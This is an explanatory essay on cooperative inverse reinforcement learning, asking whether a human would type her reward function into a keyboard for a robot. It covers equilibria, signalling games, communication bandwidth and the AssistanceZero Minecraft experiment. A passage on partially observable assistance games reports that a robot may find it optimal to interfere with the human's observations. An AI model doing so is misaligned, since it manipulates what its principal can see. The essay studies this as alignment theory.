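# Would a human type in the reward function and leave the robot to act alone? The keyboard case in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

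## The game and the question about the keyboard

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model in which a human and a robot play a game and receive the same reward. Only the human knows what earns the reward, and the robot has to work it out from what she does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want.

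In June 2021 Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on research into existential risk from AI, asked Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, about a version of the game in which the human can type on a keyboard. Filan suggested that in at least one equilibrium she types in her reward function and then sits back while the robot does everything else, which he found "kind of scary". Hadfield-Menell agreed and called this a communication equilibrium, in which her actions are symbols that encode her preferences and can carry a lot of information. He also called it "incredibly brittle", because if the robot decodes the symbols by a different rule from the one she used, nothing limits how badly it may act.

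### Rewards, policies and a dirty cup

The Markov decision process is the standard model of one agent making a series of decisions. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy picks an action in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

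Suppose a woman finds yesterday's cup unwashed. Coffee in a clean cup gives her a reward of 10, coffee in a dirty one 6, and washing up −1. With γ at 0.9, pouring at once gives her 6, while washing first and pouring on the next step gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so her best policy is to wash first. Her housemate doesn't mind a dirty cup and gets 10 either way, so he pours at once. The kitchen works the same way for both of them, and only their reward functions differ. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separates the environment from the goal for this reason. With enough data, an observer can learn how the kitchen works, but can infer the goal from behaviour only by assuming something about how goals produce behaviour.

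Planning methods start from a reward function, and people who write one by hand can get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for the act of cleaning up dirt. The optimal policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again indefinitely.

### Learning the reward by watching

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. In the Bayesian version, the robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and revises these probabilities as it watches the person. The probability distribution it holds at any moment is called its belief. To revise its belief, the robot needs a model of how people choose. Hadfield-Menell uses a common one, due to Ramachandran and Amir, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Q is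 the total discounted reward that the action leads to, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose the robot in the kitchen initially assigns equal probability to the person being fussy about cups and being indifferent to them. Washing is worth 8 to either type of person, while pouring is worth 6 to a fussy person and 10 to an indifferent one. With β = 1, a fussy person washes with probability 0.88 and an indifferent one with probability 0.12. Seeing the person wash a cup therefore raises the robot's probability that they are fussy from 0.5 to 0.88, and seeing them wash another the next morning raises it to 0.98.

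Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws with simply letting the robot act on what it has learned. The obvious one is that a robot which adopts the human's reward function as its own will try to get coffee for itself. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink a coffee. This flaw is easy to repair by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the human's reward, so that the next morning it makes her coffee while she washes her face.

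The other, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently for the task alone, as if no robot were there to learn from her. The 2016 paper calls this assumption demonstration by expert. But making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach anyone to make coffee. A teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, and a learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. None of this fits the IRL model, and neither does typing in a reward function. If a person typed out her preferences, a robot running plain IRL would, if anything, infer from her actions that she liked typing. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that under IRL a person cannot describe her goals in natural language; she can only show the system how she would like it to talk.

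### The players and their moves

CIRL repairs both flaws by making the human a player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

- S is the set of world states, such as a dirty cup, a clean cup or coffee on the table.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. They may differ entirely.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
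- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, is the human's, and it stays the same throughout the game.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, a single number that goes to both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the prior, the probability distribution over the first state and θ. Both players know it.
- γ is the discount factor, as before.

The game begins with a random draw of the first state and θ from P₀. Only the human observes θ. At every step, the human and the robot both see the current state, choose their actions simultaneously, and then see each other's actions. The robot collects rewards but cannot see them, so its policy may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, from which it could otherwise have inferred much about θ.

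Later work varies these details. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the human move first and lets the robot see her action before choosing its own. Hadfield-Menell described the game to Filan in the same way. This order matters little for the keyboard, since it only determines whether the robot can use a typed message at once or one step later. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes larger changes, in that the human's preference can differ from round to round and the assistant does see each round's reward.

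Many authors treat "assistance game" as the newer name for CIRL. Hadfield-Menell himself uses it for a wider class of games, in which a machine helps a person without full information about that person's goal, and he regards CIRL as the simplest case.

In a CIRL game the robot's belief is its probability distribution over θ, and Bayes' rule updates it after each human action:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × πᴴ(aᴴ | s; θ)

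Here πᴴ is the human's policy, which may depend on what has happened so far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some best pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief. But the belief update depends on the human's whole policy, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress, so an action has no fixed meaning. If she washes a cup for the sake of the coffee, the washed cup is evidence that she is fussy, but if the two players have agreed that washing means "any cup will do", it is evidence that she isn't.

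### Who decides that there is a keyboard

The definition leaves Aᴴ open. Whoever builds the model chooses what the human can do, and the keyboard question turns on that choice.

In the 2016 paper's worked example, the human can tell the robot very little about her preferences. She and the robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She acts once, making two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then acts once, alone, making 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Because she has only three possible actions, she can send at most three different signals about θ.

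If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one of each item is worth 1.00, so a human who considers only her own two items makes staples. The robot takes this to mean she prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. In the optimal equilibrium, she does this whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, to teach the robot her preferences, since the model gives her no other way to communicate them.

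If she also has a keyboard, and using it doesn't reduce the reward, she can type "0.49" and still make her two staples, which raises the total to 51.02. The gain is tiny because a robot with three options has little use for a more exact θ. A full statement of θ could be more useful to a robot with more varied options.

One chapter of Hadfield-Menell's thesis studies a human whose only available action is to write down a proxy reward, a stand-in for her true reward function. In another example from the thesis, the human can either name today's drink or spend five minutes specifying her general coffee preferences through an interface. The five minutes are worthwhile only if she takes into account what the robot will do for her on later mornings.

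### Best pairs, equilibria and people

Filan's phrase "at least one of the equilibria" is a weaker claim than it may seem. A policy pair is one policy for the human and one for the robot. An optimal policy pair has the highest expected shared reward, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. An equilibrium is a policy pair in which neither player can raise that reward by changing only their own policy. Every optimal pair is an equilibrium, because if one player could raise the reward alone, the pair would not be optimal.

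The converse fails, as a keyboard example shows. Suppose the human types text unrelated to θ and the robot ignores whatever appears on the screen. The human gains nothing by typing something informative, because the robot would ignore it, and the robot loses nothing by ignoring text unrelated to θ. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this too is an equilibrium, even though both would gain from using the keyboard to communicate θ.

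Hadfield-Menell proves the general point with a robot that may later meet lava. The human either likes or dislikes lava, and she gives her demonstration on ground where this preference makes no difference and several routes are equally good for her. If she picks among those routes at random, the robot learns nothing about her preference and has to guess. If she takes one route when she likes lava and another when she dislikes it, the robot gets her preference right every time. Both arrangements are equilibria, but the one in which her route signals her preference earns more reward.

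Neither concept predicts what people will do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that computing an optimal policy pair is "not the same as 'solving'" the game, because the computation treats both players as programmable, and the human is not. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues quantify part of the difficulty for two players who start with no common language and learn separately over many rounds. In the long run, the algorithms they give for both players earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the reward of the best policy pair. They also prove that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction across all such games, so a good policy pair may exist and still be hard for the players to find.

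Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, a way to state assumptions about a person and a machine and see what follows from them. He did not think that building current systems as solutions to such games would by itself do much about existential risk, because inference methods at the time could not track uncertainty about goals well enough. Researchers have since tried to build on a larger scale, which makes the behaviour of good policy pairs a more practical matter than it was in 2021. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies mostly handled about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, whereas its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

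When Filan asked how one should think about equilibrium analysis, Hadfield-Menell answered, "Carefully." He said it is mainly useful for finding limits. If even the best policy pair leaves the robot ignorant of part of what the human wants, neither side can fix that with a cleverer strategy, and the two need more interaction before anyone deploys the robot. He acknowledged that people do sometimes drift towards a best response to their machines, as when someone avoids clicking on a video for fear of getting more like it. He preferred to discuss the keyboard in terms of pairs of strategies, whether or not they were in equilibrium, and to ask how each pair fares when something goes wrong.

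Filan's remark combines three questions: whether the human would type in θ, whether she would then leave, and whether it would be bad if she did. Whether she types depends on what she gives up by typing and on whether she can put θ into symbols at all. Typing θ does not settle whether she leaves, because once the robot knows θ, the two players face what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat as one planning problem over both players' actions, and the best plan may still require her to act. Inside the game, if her message is true and the robot reads it correctly, it is hard to see how her leaving could be bad, since the robot is then maximising exactly her reward. Any danger would have to come from the robot misreading the message, from her misstating the reward function, or from the robot becoming certain of the wrong goal.

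## Why stating the reward function is optimal when messages are free

A message is free if the robot can see it, sending it doesn't affect the reward, and the human can send it in the same step as any other action, such as washing a cup. We can add free messages to a CIRL game by replacing the human's action aᴴ with a pair (aᴴ, m), where m comes from a set of messages M and affects neither the next state nor the reward. Economists call such messages cheap talk. If M contains at least as many messages as Θ contains reward parameters, the human can assign a different message to each θ.

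In any such game, one optimal pair of policies is for the human to send θ with her first action and for the robot to act on it from then on. The proof derives an upper bound on the reward any pair can achieve, then shows that this pair achieves it.

### The ceiling

If both players knew θ, they could plan like a single agent who controls both bodies. Let W(s; θ) be the highest expected reward they could then earn from any state s.

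In the real game only the human knows θ, and no policy pair can earn more than the average of W(s₀; θ) over the prior. For any fixed θ, two players who both know θ could copy exactly what a given pair does, with the robot ignoring its extra knowledge. So the pair earns at most W(s₀; θ) at every θ, and averaging over the prior gives the bound.

If messages are free, the human moves first, and the robot sees her action before choosing its own, the two can reach this ceiling. She types θ, the robot decodes it, and from the first step they follow the best plan for players who both know θ.

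In the original definition, though, they move simultaneously, and the robot must choose its first action before any message arrives. That lowers the ceiling to

U(s₀) = max over aᴿ of E_θ [ max over aᴴ of ( R(s₀, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ E[W(s₁; θ)] ) ]

where the expectation over θ uses the prior given s₀. The robot's maximum stands outside this expectation because the robot has to pick one first action for all values of θ. The human's stands inside because she knows θ and can pick a different action for each. From the next step on, no pair can do better than W. Randomizing doesn't help the robot either, since it only averages over first actions that each earn at most U. To reach U, the robot takes the best blind action, the human takes her best accompanying action and types θ in the same step, and from the robot's second action on they follow the informed players' plan.

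The kitchen example shows how much reward the blind step can lose. Suppose the robot does all the housework, the human has only a keyboard, and she is equally likely to be fussy about cups or indifferent. With the same rewards as before, a robot without a message earns 8 on average whether it washes first or pours at once. If it reads her message before it moves, it earns 8 from the fussy human and 10 from the indifferent one, an average of 9. If they move simultaneously and waiting carries no penalty beyond the discount, the robot does best to wait a step for the message, which earns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The delay removes most of the gain because the task is only two steps long and each step of delay reduces the reward by a tenth. In a long game with γ close to 1, waiting one step reduces the total reward only slightly.

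### Why she has no reason to lie

A pair that reaches the ceiling is optimal, and with a shared reward every optimal pair is an equilibrium. The human also has no incentive to misstate her parameter. If she types θ′ when her parameter is θ, the robot carries out its part of the plan that is best for θ′, and nothing she does alongside it can get more reward than the plan that is best for θ. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course on game theory, gives the general condition for a fully revealing equilibrium, which is that no sender prefers the response another type of sender would get. This condition always holds when the sender and receiver have common interests.

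If the players' interests differ even slightly, full revelation may not be an equilibrium. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the sender privately knows a number (0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4), and the receiver wants to choose an action equal to it. The sender would like the action to be 3/16 higher, and each player's loss is the square of the distance from their preferred action. If the receiver believes her, a sender whose number is 0 ends up 3/16 from her ideal by telling the truth and only 1/16 from it by claiming to have 1/4. She would therefore lie, so full revelation isn't an equilibrium in this example.

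*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a sender can communicate when her private number can lie anywhere on a scale and she wants a different action from the one the receiver wants. The sender in effect divides the scale into intervals and reports only which interval her number is in. If the number is uniform between 0 and 1, even wanting the action to be 1/20 higher than the receiver does limits her to at most three intervals, with cuts at 2/15 and 7/15.

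In a CIRL game, the human and the robot receive the same reward by definition. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a robot whose actual objective differs even slightly from the human's.

### Babbling

The proof does not rule out other equilibria, including one in which the human types text unrelated to θ and the robot ignores it. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, calls this a babbling equilibrium. Each message has the same probability under every θ, so the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule and the robot is right to keep its prior. Sobel points out that communication can break down completely even between players with identical interests.

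The philosopher David Lewis introduced games of this kind in his study of how language can rest on convention. In his story, the sexton of Boston's Old North Church hangs zero, one or two lanterns to tell Paul Revere whether the British troops are staying home, setting out by land or setting out by sea. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of experiments on communication, makes the three cases equally likely and gives both men a payoff of 8 if Revere responds correctly and 0 otherwise.

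The sexton has 27 possible rules for choosing a signal, since each of the three cases can go with any of three signals. Six rules give each case its own signal, and these earn 8. Eighteen use one signal for two of the cases, so Revere has to guess between them, and earn 5.33 on average. Three use the same signal for all three cases and earn 2.67, the same as babbling. Each rule is part of some equilibrium.

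Most of the methods game theorists use to discard implausible equilibria restrict what the receiver may believe after a message that nobody was supposed to send. Blume and colleagues explain that these restrictions have no effect here, because a sender who babbles by randomizing over all the messages leaves none of them unexpected.

A language whose words have a meaning before the game starts does help. Sobel describes a test due to Joseph Farrell. Suppose the players are in some equilibrium, and the sender uses a message that literally means "my type is in this set". If exactly the types in that set would gain from the receiver believing it, the receiver has good reason to believe it, and the equilibrium fails the test. In the babbling equilibrium, Revere goes home whatever he sees. If the sexton shouts "by sea", only a sexton who has seen the troops set out by sea gains from being believed,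 so Revere should believe him and the equilibrium fails. The test is too demanding for many games with conflicting interests, where Sobel reports that there may be no equilibrium that passes. With common interests, a fully revealing equilibrium always passes, because each type already gets the best possible outcome and has nothing to gain from a new message.

A human typing plain English to a robot that understands English is therefore better placed to reach a good equilibrium than one pressing unlabelled keys. But two players who adapt to each other are not guaranteed to reach one. *General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, a short technical note, gives conditions under which the players converge to an equilibrium, but leaves open how to ensure that it is efficient.

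A free keyboard also creates many good equilibria. With ten reward parameters and ten messages, 10! = 3,628,800 codes give each parameter its own message, and all of them are equally good because messages are free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that having several optimal pairs creates a coordination problem, which they leave to future work. The optimality proof assumes that the players have solved this problem and that the robot decodes the message with the same code the human used.

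### Paperclips, staples and a keyboard

How much a free message adds depends on how much the robot would have learned without it. The paperclip and staple game, in which the human makes two items and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each, is small enough to calculate this exactly. Let θ, the value of a paperclip, be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with no discounting. The expected totals below were calculated from these payoffs for this report, and the paper does not include them.

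The robot acts last and alone, so it will learn nothing more about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 2, that in this position it should act as if θ were equal to its mean estimate. In this game the reason is that the reward is linear in θ. The expected value of p paperclips and q staples is

E[θp + (1 − θ)q] = θ̄p + (1 − θ̄)q

where θ̄ is the mean of the robot's belief, so how widely the belief is spread makes no difference. (It would matter if the robot could still learn something before acting.) Paperclips are then worth 90θ̄, staples 90(1 − θ̄) and the mixed batch 50. The robot makes paperclips if θ̄ is above 5/9, staples if it is below 4/9, and the mixed batch in between.

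The paper illustrates the theorem with a human who makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. When the robot sees two staples, its belief about θ is uniform between 0 and 1/3, and it acts as though θ were 1/6. This policy pair earns 68.11 in expectation.

A human who follows demonstration by expert makes staples when θ is below 0.5, paperclips when it is above, and one of each only at exactly 0.5. Together, her items are worth 1.50 on average. The robot's mean estimate of θ is then 0.25 or 0.75, so it makes 90 of whatever she made, which adds 67.50 on average, for a total of 69.00. The previous policy regularly uses a third signal but earns less, because it has a human with θ at 0.35 ask for a mixed batch when staples would be worth more.

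Theorem 3 of the paper is that demonstration by expert is not always her best response to a robot that expects it. Suppose the robot does expect it and so reads one of each as a sign that θ is 0.5. The human now has three outcomes to choose from:

- two paperclips from her and 90 from the robot, worth 92θ
- one of each from her and 50 of each from the robot, worth 51
- two staples from her and 90 from the robot, worth 92(1 − θ)

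The middle option is best when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, about 11 per cent of the time. In that range it earns 2.5 more on average than expert demonstration, with a maximum gain of 5 at θ = 0.5. The human's change of policy raises the robot's mean estimate of θ from 0.75 to 0.78 when she makes two paperclips, but none of the robot's responses change. This single revision therefore brings the players to the equilibrium that the paper describes, with an average total reward of 69.27.

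*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the same step to solve larger games. Once the robot's plan fixes its response to each of the human's actions, her best action at each θ can be found by comparing a few totals. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to search through every rule she might follow, and the number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters.

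With a free keyboard, the human can make whichever two items she likes best and also type θ. The robot acts after her, so it knows θ before its first step, and the expected total rises to 69.28, the maximum for this game. The keyboard adds 0.006, mainly because she no longer has to make one of each item to get the robot to make the mixed batch.

If typing takes up the turn in which she would have made her items, she loses 1.50 and the total falls to 67.78. She is then better off never typing, because for every response she might want from the robot, she can make a pair of items that leads to it and also has value of its own.

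Without the keyboard, this game has no babbling equilibrium, because the items she makes have value. If the robot ignored what she made, she would make what she preferred, and a robot that can see her preference shouldn't ignore it. Bad equilibria are still possible. In one, she makes two staples to ask for paperclips and two paperclips to ask for staples. This equilibrium yields 68.28, less than demonstration by expert, which isn't an equilibrium.

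A keyboard would not help in the cooking game that Malik and colleagues use to test their method. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two slices of bread and one portion of meat, or a soup, which takes one bread, one meat and two tomatoes. Each player may prepare one ingredient per step. Malik and colleagues assume that the human cannot tell the robot which dish she wants, to reflect how hard people find it to specify their goals. But she can show the robot which dish she wants by starting with bread for a sandwich or a tomato for soup. She needs that ingredient anyway, and the robot can prepare the meat in the meantime, since both dishes require it. They finish in two steps, which is as fast as two players could if both knew the dish from the start.

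### When her other actions convey too little

The keyboard becomes valuable in the paperclip game if the human can make only one paperclip and one staple, whatever her preference. Her two items are then always worth 1 in total and give the robot no information about what she prefers. Without the keyboard, the robot's mean estimate stays at 0.5, it makes 50 of each, and the total value is 51.

A free keyboard raises this to 68.78, a gain of 17.78. Babbling is possible again, and it eliminates the entire gain because the keyboard is her only way to inform the robot.

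If typing uses up her turn and she always types, the total is 67.78. So she would gladly give up her own two items, worth 1, to tell the robot what to do with its 90 or 100. She can do slightly better by typing only some of the time. Suppose the players agree that she will type only to ask for staples or a mixed batch, and that the robot should make paperclips if she makes her two items as usual, even though that action has no natural connection to paperclips. She then keeps her turn about 46 per cent of the time, and the total is 68.23.

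| What the human can make | How she informs the robot | Her items | Robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two items | Demonstration by expert | 1.50 | 67.50 | 69.00 |
| Any two items | Optimal equilibrium without a keyboard | 1.49 | 67.78 | 69.27 |
| Any two items | Free keyboard | 1.50 | 67.78 | 69.28 |
| Any two items | Always types, at the cost of her turn | 0 | 67.78 | 67.78 |
| One of each only | No keyboard, or babbling on a free one | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |
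| One of each only | Free keyboard | 1.00 | 67.78 | 68.78 |
| One of each only | Always types, at the cost of her turn | 0 | 67.78 | 67.78 |
| One of each only | Types only when she doesn't want paperclips | 0.46 | 67.77 | 68.23 |

She doesn't need to type θ itself in any of these cases. The robot has three options, so typing "paperclips", "staples" or "both" works as well as typing a number to any number of decimal places. Wolitzky gives the general argument. If we replace each message in any equilibrium with the response it produces, the sender in effect recommends a response and the receiver follows it. Neither has a new reason to deviate, and the outcome is the same. So in many settings, the players need no more messages than the receiver has actions.

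The human and the robot can often manage with fewer words. If the human makes one of each item and can send only "paperclips" or "staples", the total is 68.50, so this single choice adds 17.50 of the 17.78 that a full statement of θ would add. A third word, "both", helps only when θ is close to 0.5, and even then it gains little. When he spoke to Filan, Hadfield-Menell compared the limit on such communication to Huffman coding, which gives short strings to frequent messages and longer ones to rare messages. Here the human would ask for paperclips or staples with probability 4/9 each and for both with probability 1/9, so a Huffman code in zeros and ones would use 1.56 symbols per request on average.

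An exact θ is worth sending when the robot's best action changes with every small change in θ. Suppose the robot could make any quantities p and q with p² + q² = 90², so that it could shift gradually from one product to the other. Its best output would then be in the ratio θ to 1 − θ. On average, its items would be worth 63.64 with no message, 71.15 if it knew only which product she preferred, and 73.05 if it knew θ exactly. Rounding θ would always lose some value, though most of the gain would still come from learning which product she prefers.

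## What the human must be able to do and know

Stating θ once, at the start of the game, is optimal if six conditions hold:

- The human has enough distinguishable actions, or sequences of actions, to give each reward parameter its own message.
- These actions cost her little or nothing.
- The robot sees them.
- The players have fixed a code before the game begins.
- The human knows θ from the start.
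- θ never changes.

None of this requires a keyboard.

### Spelling out a reward function by walking

In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches a person move around a maze and then has to act in a similar maze, where some squares are good and others bad. The person could solve her maze as well as she can and let the robot imitate her. But suppose she doesn't care what happens in the training maze and no move is worse for her than any other. Hadfield-Menell thinks this is common, because people often act in training only to produce information for the system. In that case, she can use her moves as a code instead of trying to solve the maze. For example, each square could stand for a reward value, and she could report a series of values by walking to the matching squares in order.

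The human needs only three squares in a row to encode her reward function in her movements. At each step she can go left, go right or stay, and in a CIRL game the robot sees the action itself, so even a push against the wall counts as a move. If the three options are equally easy, each step can carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, and n steps can distinguish 3ⁿ reward functions. Suppose her reward function is a weighted sum of ten features, about as many as Hadfield-Menell imagined for a robot that designs computer chips, and each weight takes one of 256 values, or 8 bits. The whole function then takes 80 bits, which would be ten bytes on a keyboard. Fifty steps are just too few, since 3⁵⁰ is about 7.2 × 10²³ and 2⁸⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, so she needs 51.

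If the game gives her fewer than 51 steps before the robot must act, she can't state the function exactly. At best, she can use one message for several reward functions that call for similar behaviour, as she does with her three actions in the paperclip game. Even if she has 51 steps, rewards that begin 51 steps late count for 40 per cent less with γ at 0.99. She does better to begin with whatever most affects the robot's early actions, so that it can start work while she is still walking.

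### Normative bandwidth

Hadfield-Menell distinguishes two kinds of information that determine what an AI system does. Objective information is about how the world will unfold, including the effects of the system's own actions. Normative information is about how to value the possible outcomes. In an assistance game, the robot gets its normative information through a limited channel, the human's behaviour, and he calls the capacity of that channel "normative bandwidth". He told Filan that when the human can use symbols that all take equal effort, the bandwidth is very high and limited only by what efficient coding allows.

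That limit depends on the prior. An efficient code, such as a Huffman code, encodes a reward function of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. The average message length is then close to the entropy of the prior, and no code that the robot can always decode has a shorter average.

In the maze, 51 steps are necessary if all 2⁸⁰ reward functions are equally likely. Suppose instead that each feature has a 90 per cent chance of having zero weight, and the other 255 possible weights share the remaining 10 per cent equally. The entropy falls from 80 bits to 12.7, and a Huffman code in left, right and stay takes between 8 and 9 steps on average. However, a human who cares about all ten features now needs about 72 steps instead of 51. The code also has no message for a reward function with zero prior probability.

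For a product with many users, Hadfield-Menell would fit the prior to data about them. For a worst-case analysis, he would have it cover as broad a set of reward functions as possible, which makes the messages longer.

He thought the tighter limit for real people was cognitive. Specifying a system completely means fixing the right action for everything it might observe, and nobody can consider all of those possibilities, even with a faster keyboard. He said he could not imagine very strange situations without experiencing them or finding an analogy. He concluded that a system should restrain some of its behaviour, such as how quickly it changes the world, according to how much it knows about people's goals.

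### What symbols cost

If sending messages reduces the reward, the human will describe θ less exactly before she stops describing it altogether. Suppose again that the robot can shift gradually from paperclips to staples, and that she sends zeros and ones, each of which halves the range in which θ can lie. From the first symbol the robot learns which product she prefers, which makes its items worth 71.15 on average. A second symbol raises this to 72.57 and a third to 72.93, close to the 73.05 the items would be worth if the robot knew θ exactly.

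If each symbol subtracts 1 from the reward, the best fixed message length is two symbols, which gives a net reward of 70.57, compared with 70.15 for one symbol and 69.93 for three. The human still types once, but rounds θ to the nearest quarter of its range.

### What the robot can see

If the robot in the maze sees only the human's square and not her actions, a push against the wall looks the same as standing still. At either end she then has two distinguishable options instead of three, so the 80 bits take 63 steps instead of 51. If the robot misses some of her messages and she can tell when this happens, she repeats them until they arrive.

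A greater difficulty is that she may know things about the world that the robot doesn't. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each player sees only part of the state and may keep receiving private information. It also adds free messages to these games, from a set large enough for her to share everything she has privately observed. In CIRL she privately observes only θ, so one message can be enough. In the wider class of games, she may have to send another whenever she sees something relevant that the robot can't.

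In these games a keyboard can also remove a reason for the robot to hide things from her. Suppose she can choose tea or coffee and sees that the tea has gone cold. She takes the coffee whatever her usual taste, so the robot learns nothing about which drink she prefers. If she couldn't see that the tea was cold, her choice would reveal her taste. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the human picks whatever has the best immediate outcome, the robot's best response may be to interfere with her observations to learn her preferences. This incentive disappears if she plays optimally or has a channel for stating her preferences. The robot may still have reason to interfere when it has private information to convey to her.

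They doubt that people would use consequential actions as a code, and partly base their definition of plausible human behaviour on that doubt. The maze code therefore shows what the mathematics permits, but is a poor guide to what a person would do.

### Building a house without a message

If the players have no code, the robot has to learn from what people do anyway. The experiment in *AssistanceZero* is a large example, in which the players build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the human knows θ, the finished house, which is given as a type of block (or air) for each of the 1,100 cells in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

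No action in this game sends a message. If one did, a fixed-length code could specify any of the roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in log₂ 10⁴⁰⁰ bits, or about 1,330. That is 166 bytes, about two lines of typed text. A simpler code, with one digit per cell, would take 1,100 digits. The researchers report that even PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, easily builds a house when it knows the goal. The hard part of their problem is inferring the goal, which a two-line message would make unnecessary.

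Here too, the human could in principle communicate the house without a message action. She can move in six directions or stand still, and none of these options changes the reward. Seven options carry 2.81 bits a step, so she could encode the house in about 470 steps, or somewhat more where blocks and edges limit her movement, and training episodes last 1,500 steps. But the researchers trained the assistant with a model of human play fitted to real people, who don't encode the house in their movements as they build. With the human's policy fixed, the assistant can only look for the best response to it.

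To build the model, the researchers recorded five people over 18 episodes. In nine of the episodes, an experienced player acted as assistant. The people saw the goal as a transparent blueprint over the game, but the assistant did not. The researchers tried eight models and chose one that combines planning with imitation of these recordings.

PPO had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time. It mostly learned that the blocks it placed were wrong, and it ended up building little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the block in each cell and the human's next action, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated human who only imitates, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the number of blocks the human placed or broke from 200 to 158. The best version of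 PPO built 7 per cent. With a simulated human who also plans, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent and cut the human's count from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate the experienced player built 3 per cent.

In a later test with real people, each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice. They then built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. Participants rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

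Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others that were wrong for the same reason. It can infer this from so few blocks because houses are regular and it has learned what they tend to look like. Nobody had to agree beforehand on what a broken block means, but breaking one conveys far less than 166 bytes would, and the human has to keep building for the assistant to keep learning.

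The researchers suggest extending the method to chatbots, with the user's and the chatbot's messages as the actions and a description of the user's task as θ. The human would then be typing to the assistant, as in the keyboard case. They expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions, especially if a task is too complex to describe in one or two messages.

A person can also combine words with ordinary actions. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) presents a method by which a robot infers what a person meant by an ambiguous instruction from what she does next. When the set of possible goals was open-ended, the method did significantly better than methods that used only her words or only her actions. So a message that doesn't single out one θ still helps, but she must also act while the robot watches.

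### A human who is still finding out what she likes

The human can type θ only if she knows it. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) changes the CIRL game so that neither player sees θ. The human sees the reward at each step and learns from it, while the robot still sees only her actions. CIRL is then the special case in which she learns θ from her first reward signal.

His example is a person who likes either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and gets a reward of 1 for the drink she likes and 0 for the other. Making the drink herself reduces the reward by 0.1. If she knows her taste, the robot should wait a day, see what she makes and then make that drink every morning. If she has tried neither, her first choice is a guess, and a robot that copies it forever gets her an average of 0.5 a day. She would do better without the robot, because she would soon settle on the right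 drink and get 0.9 a day. The best plan in this case is for the robot to make a drink on the first day so that she finds out whether she likes it, let her choose on the second, and make her choice from then on, which gets her 1 a day.

If we add a free keyboard, she can type her verdict after the first cup, and the robot can make the right drink from the second day. This saves her the 0.1 for making it herself. She still types only once, but she can't until the robot has helped her find out what to type. When Hadfield-Menell described this kind of case to Filan, he mentioned a child and a newly arrived alien as people whose first choice of drink isn't very informative.

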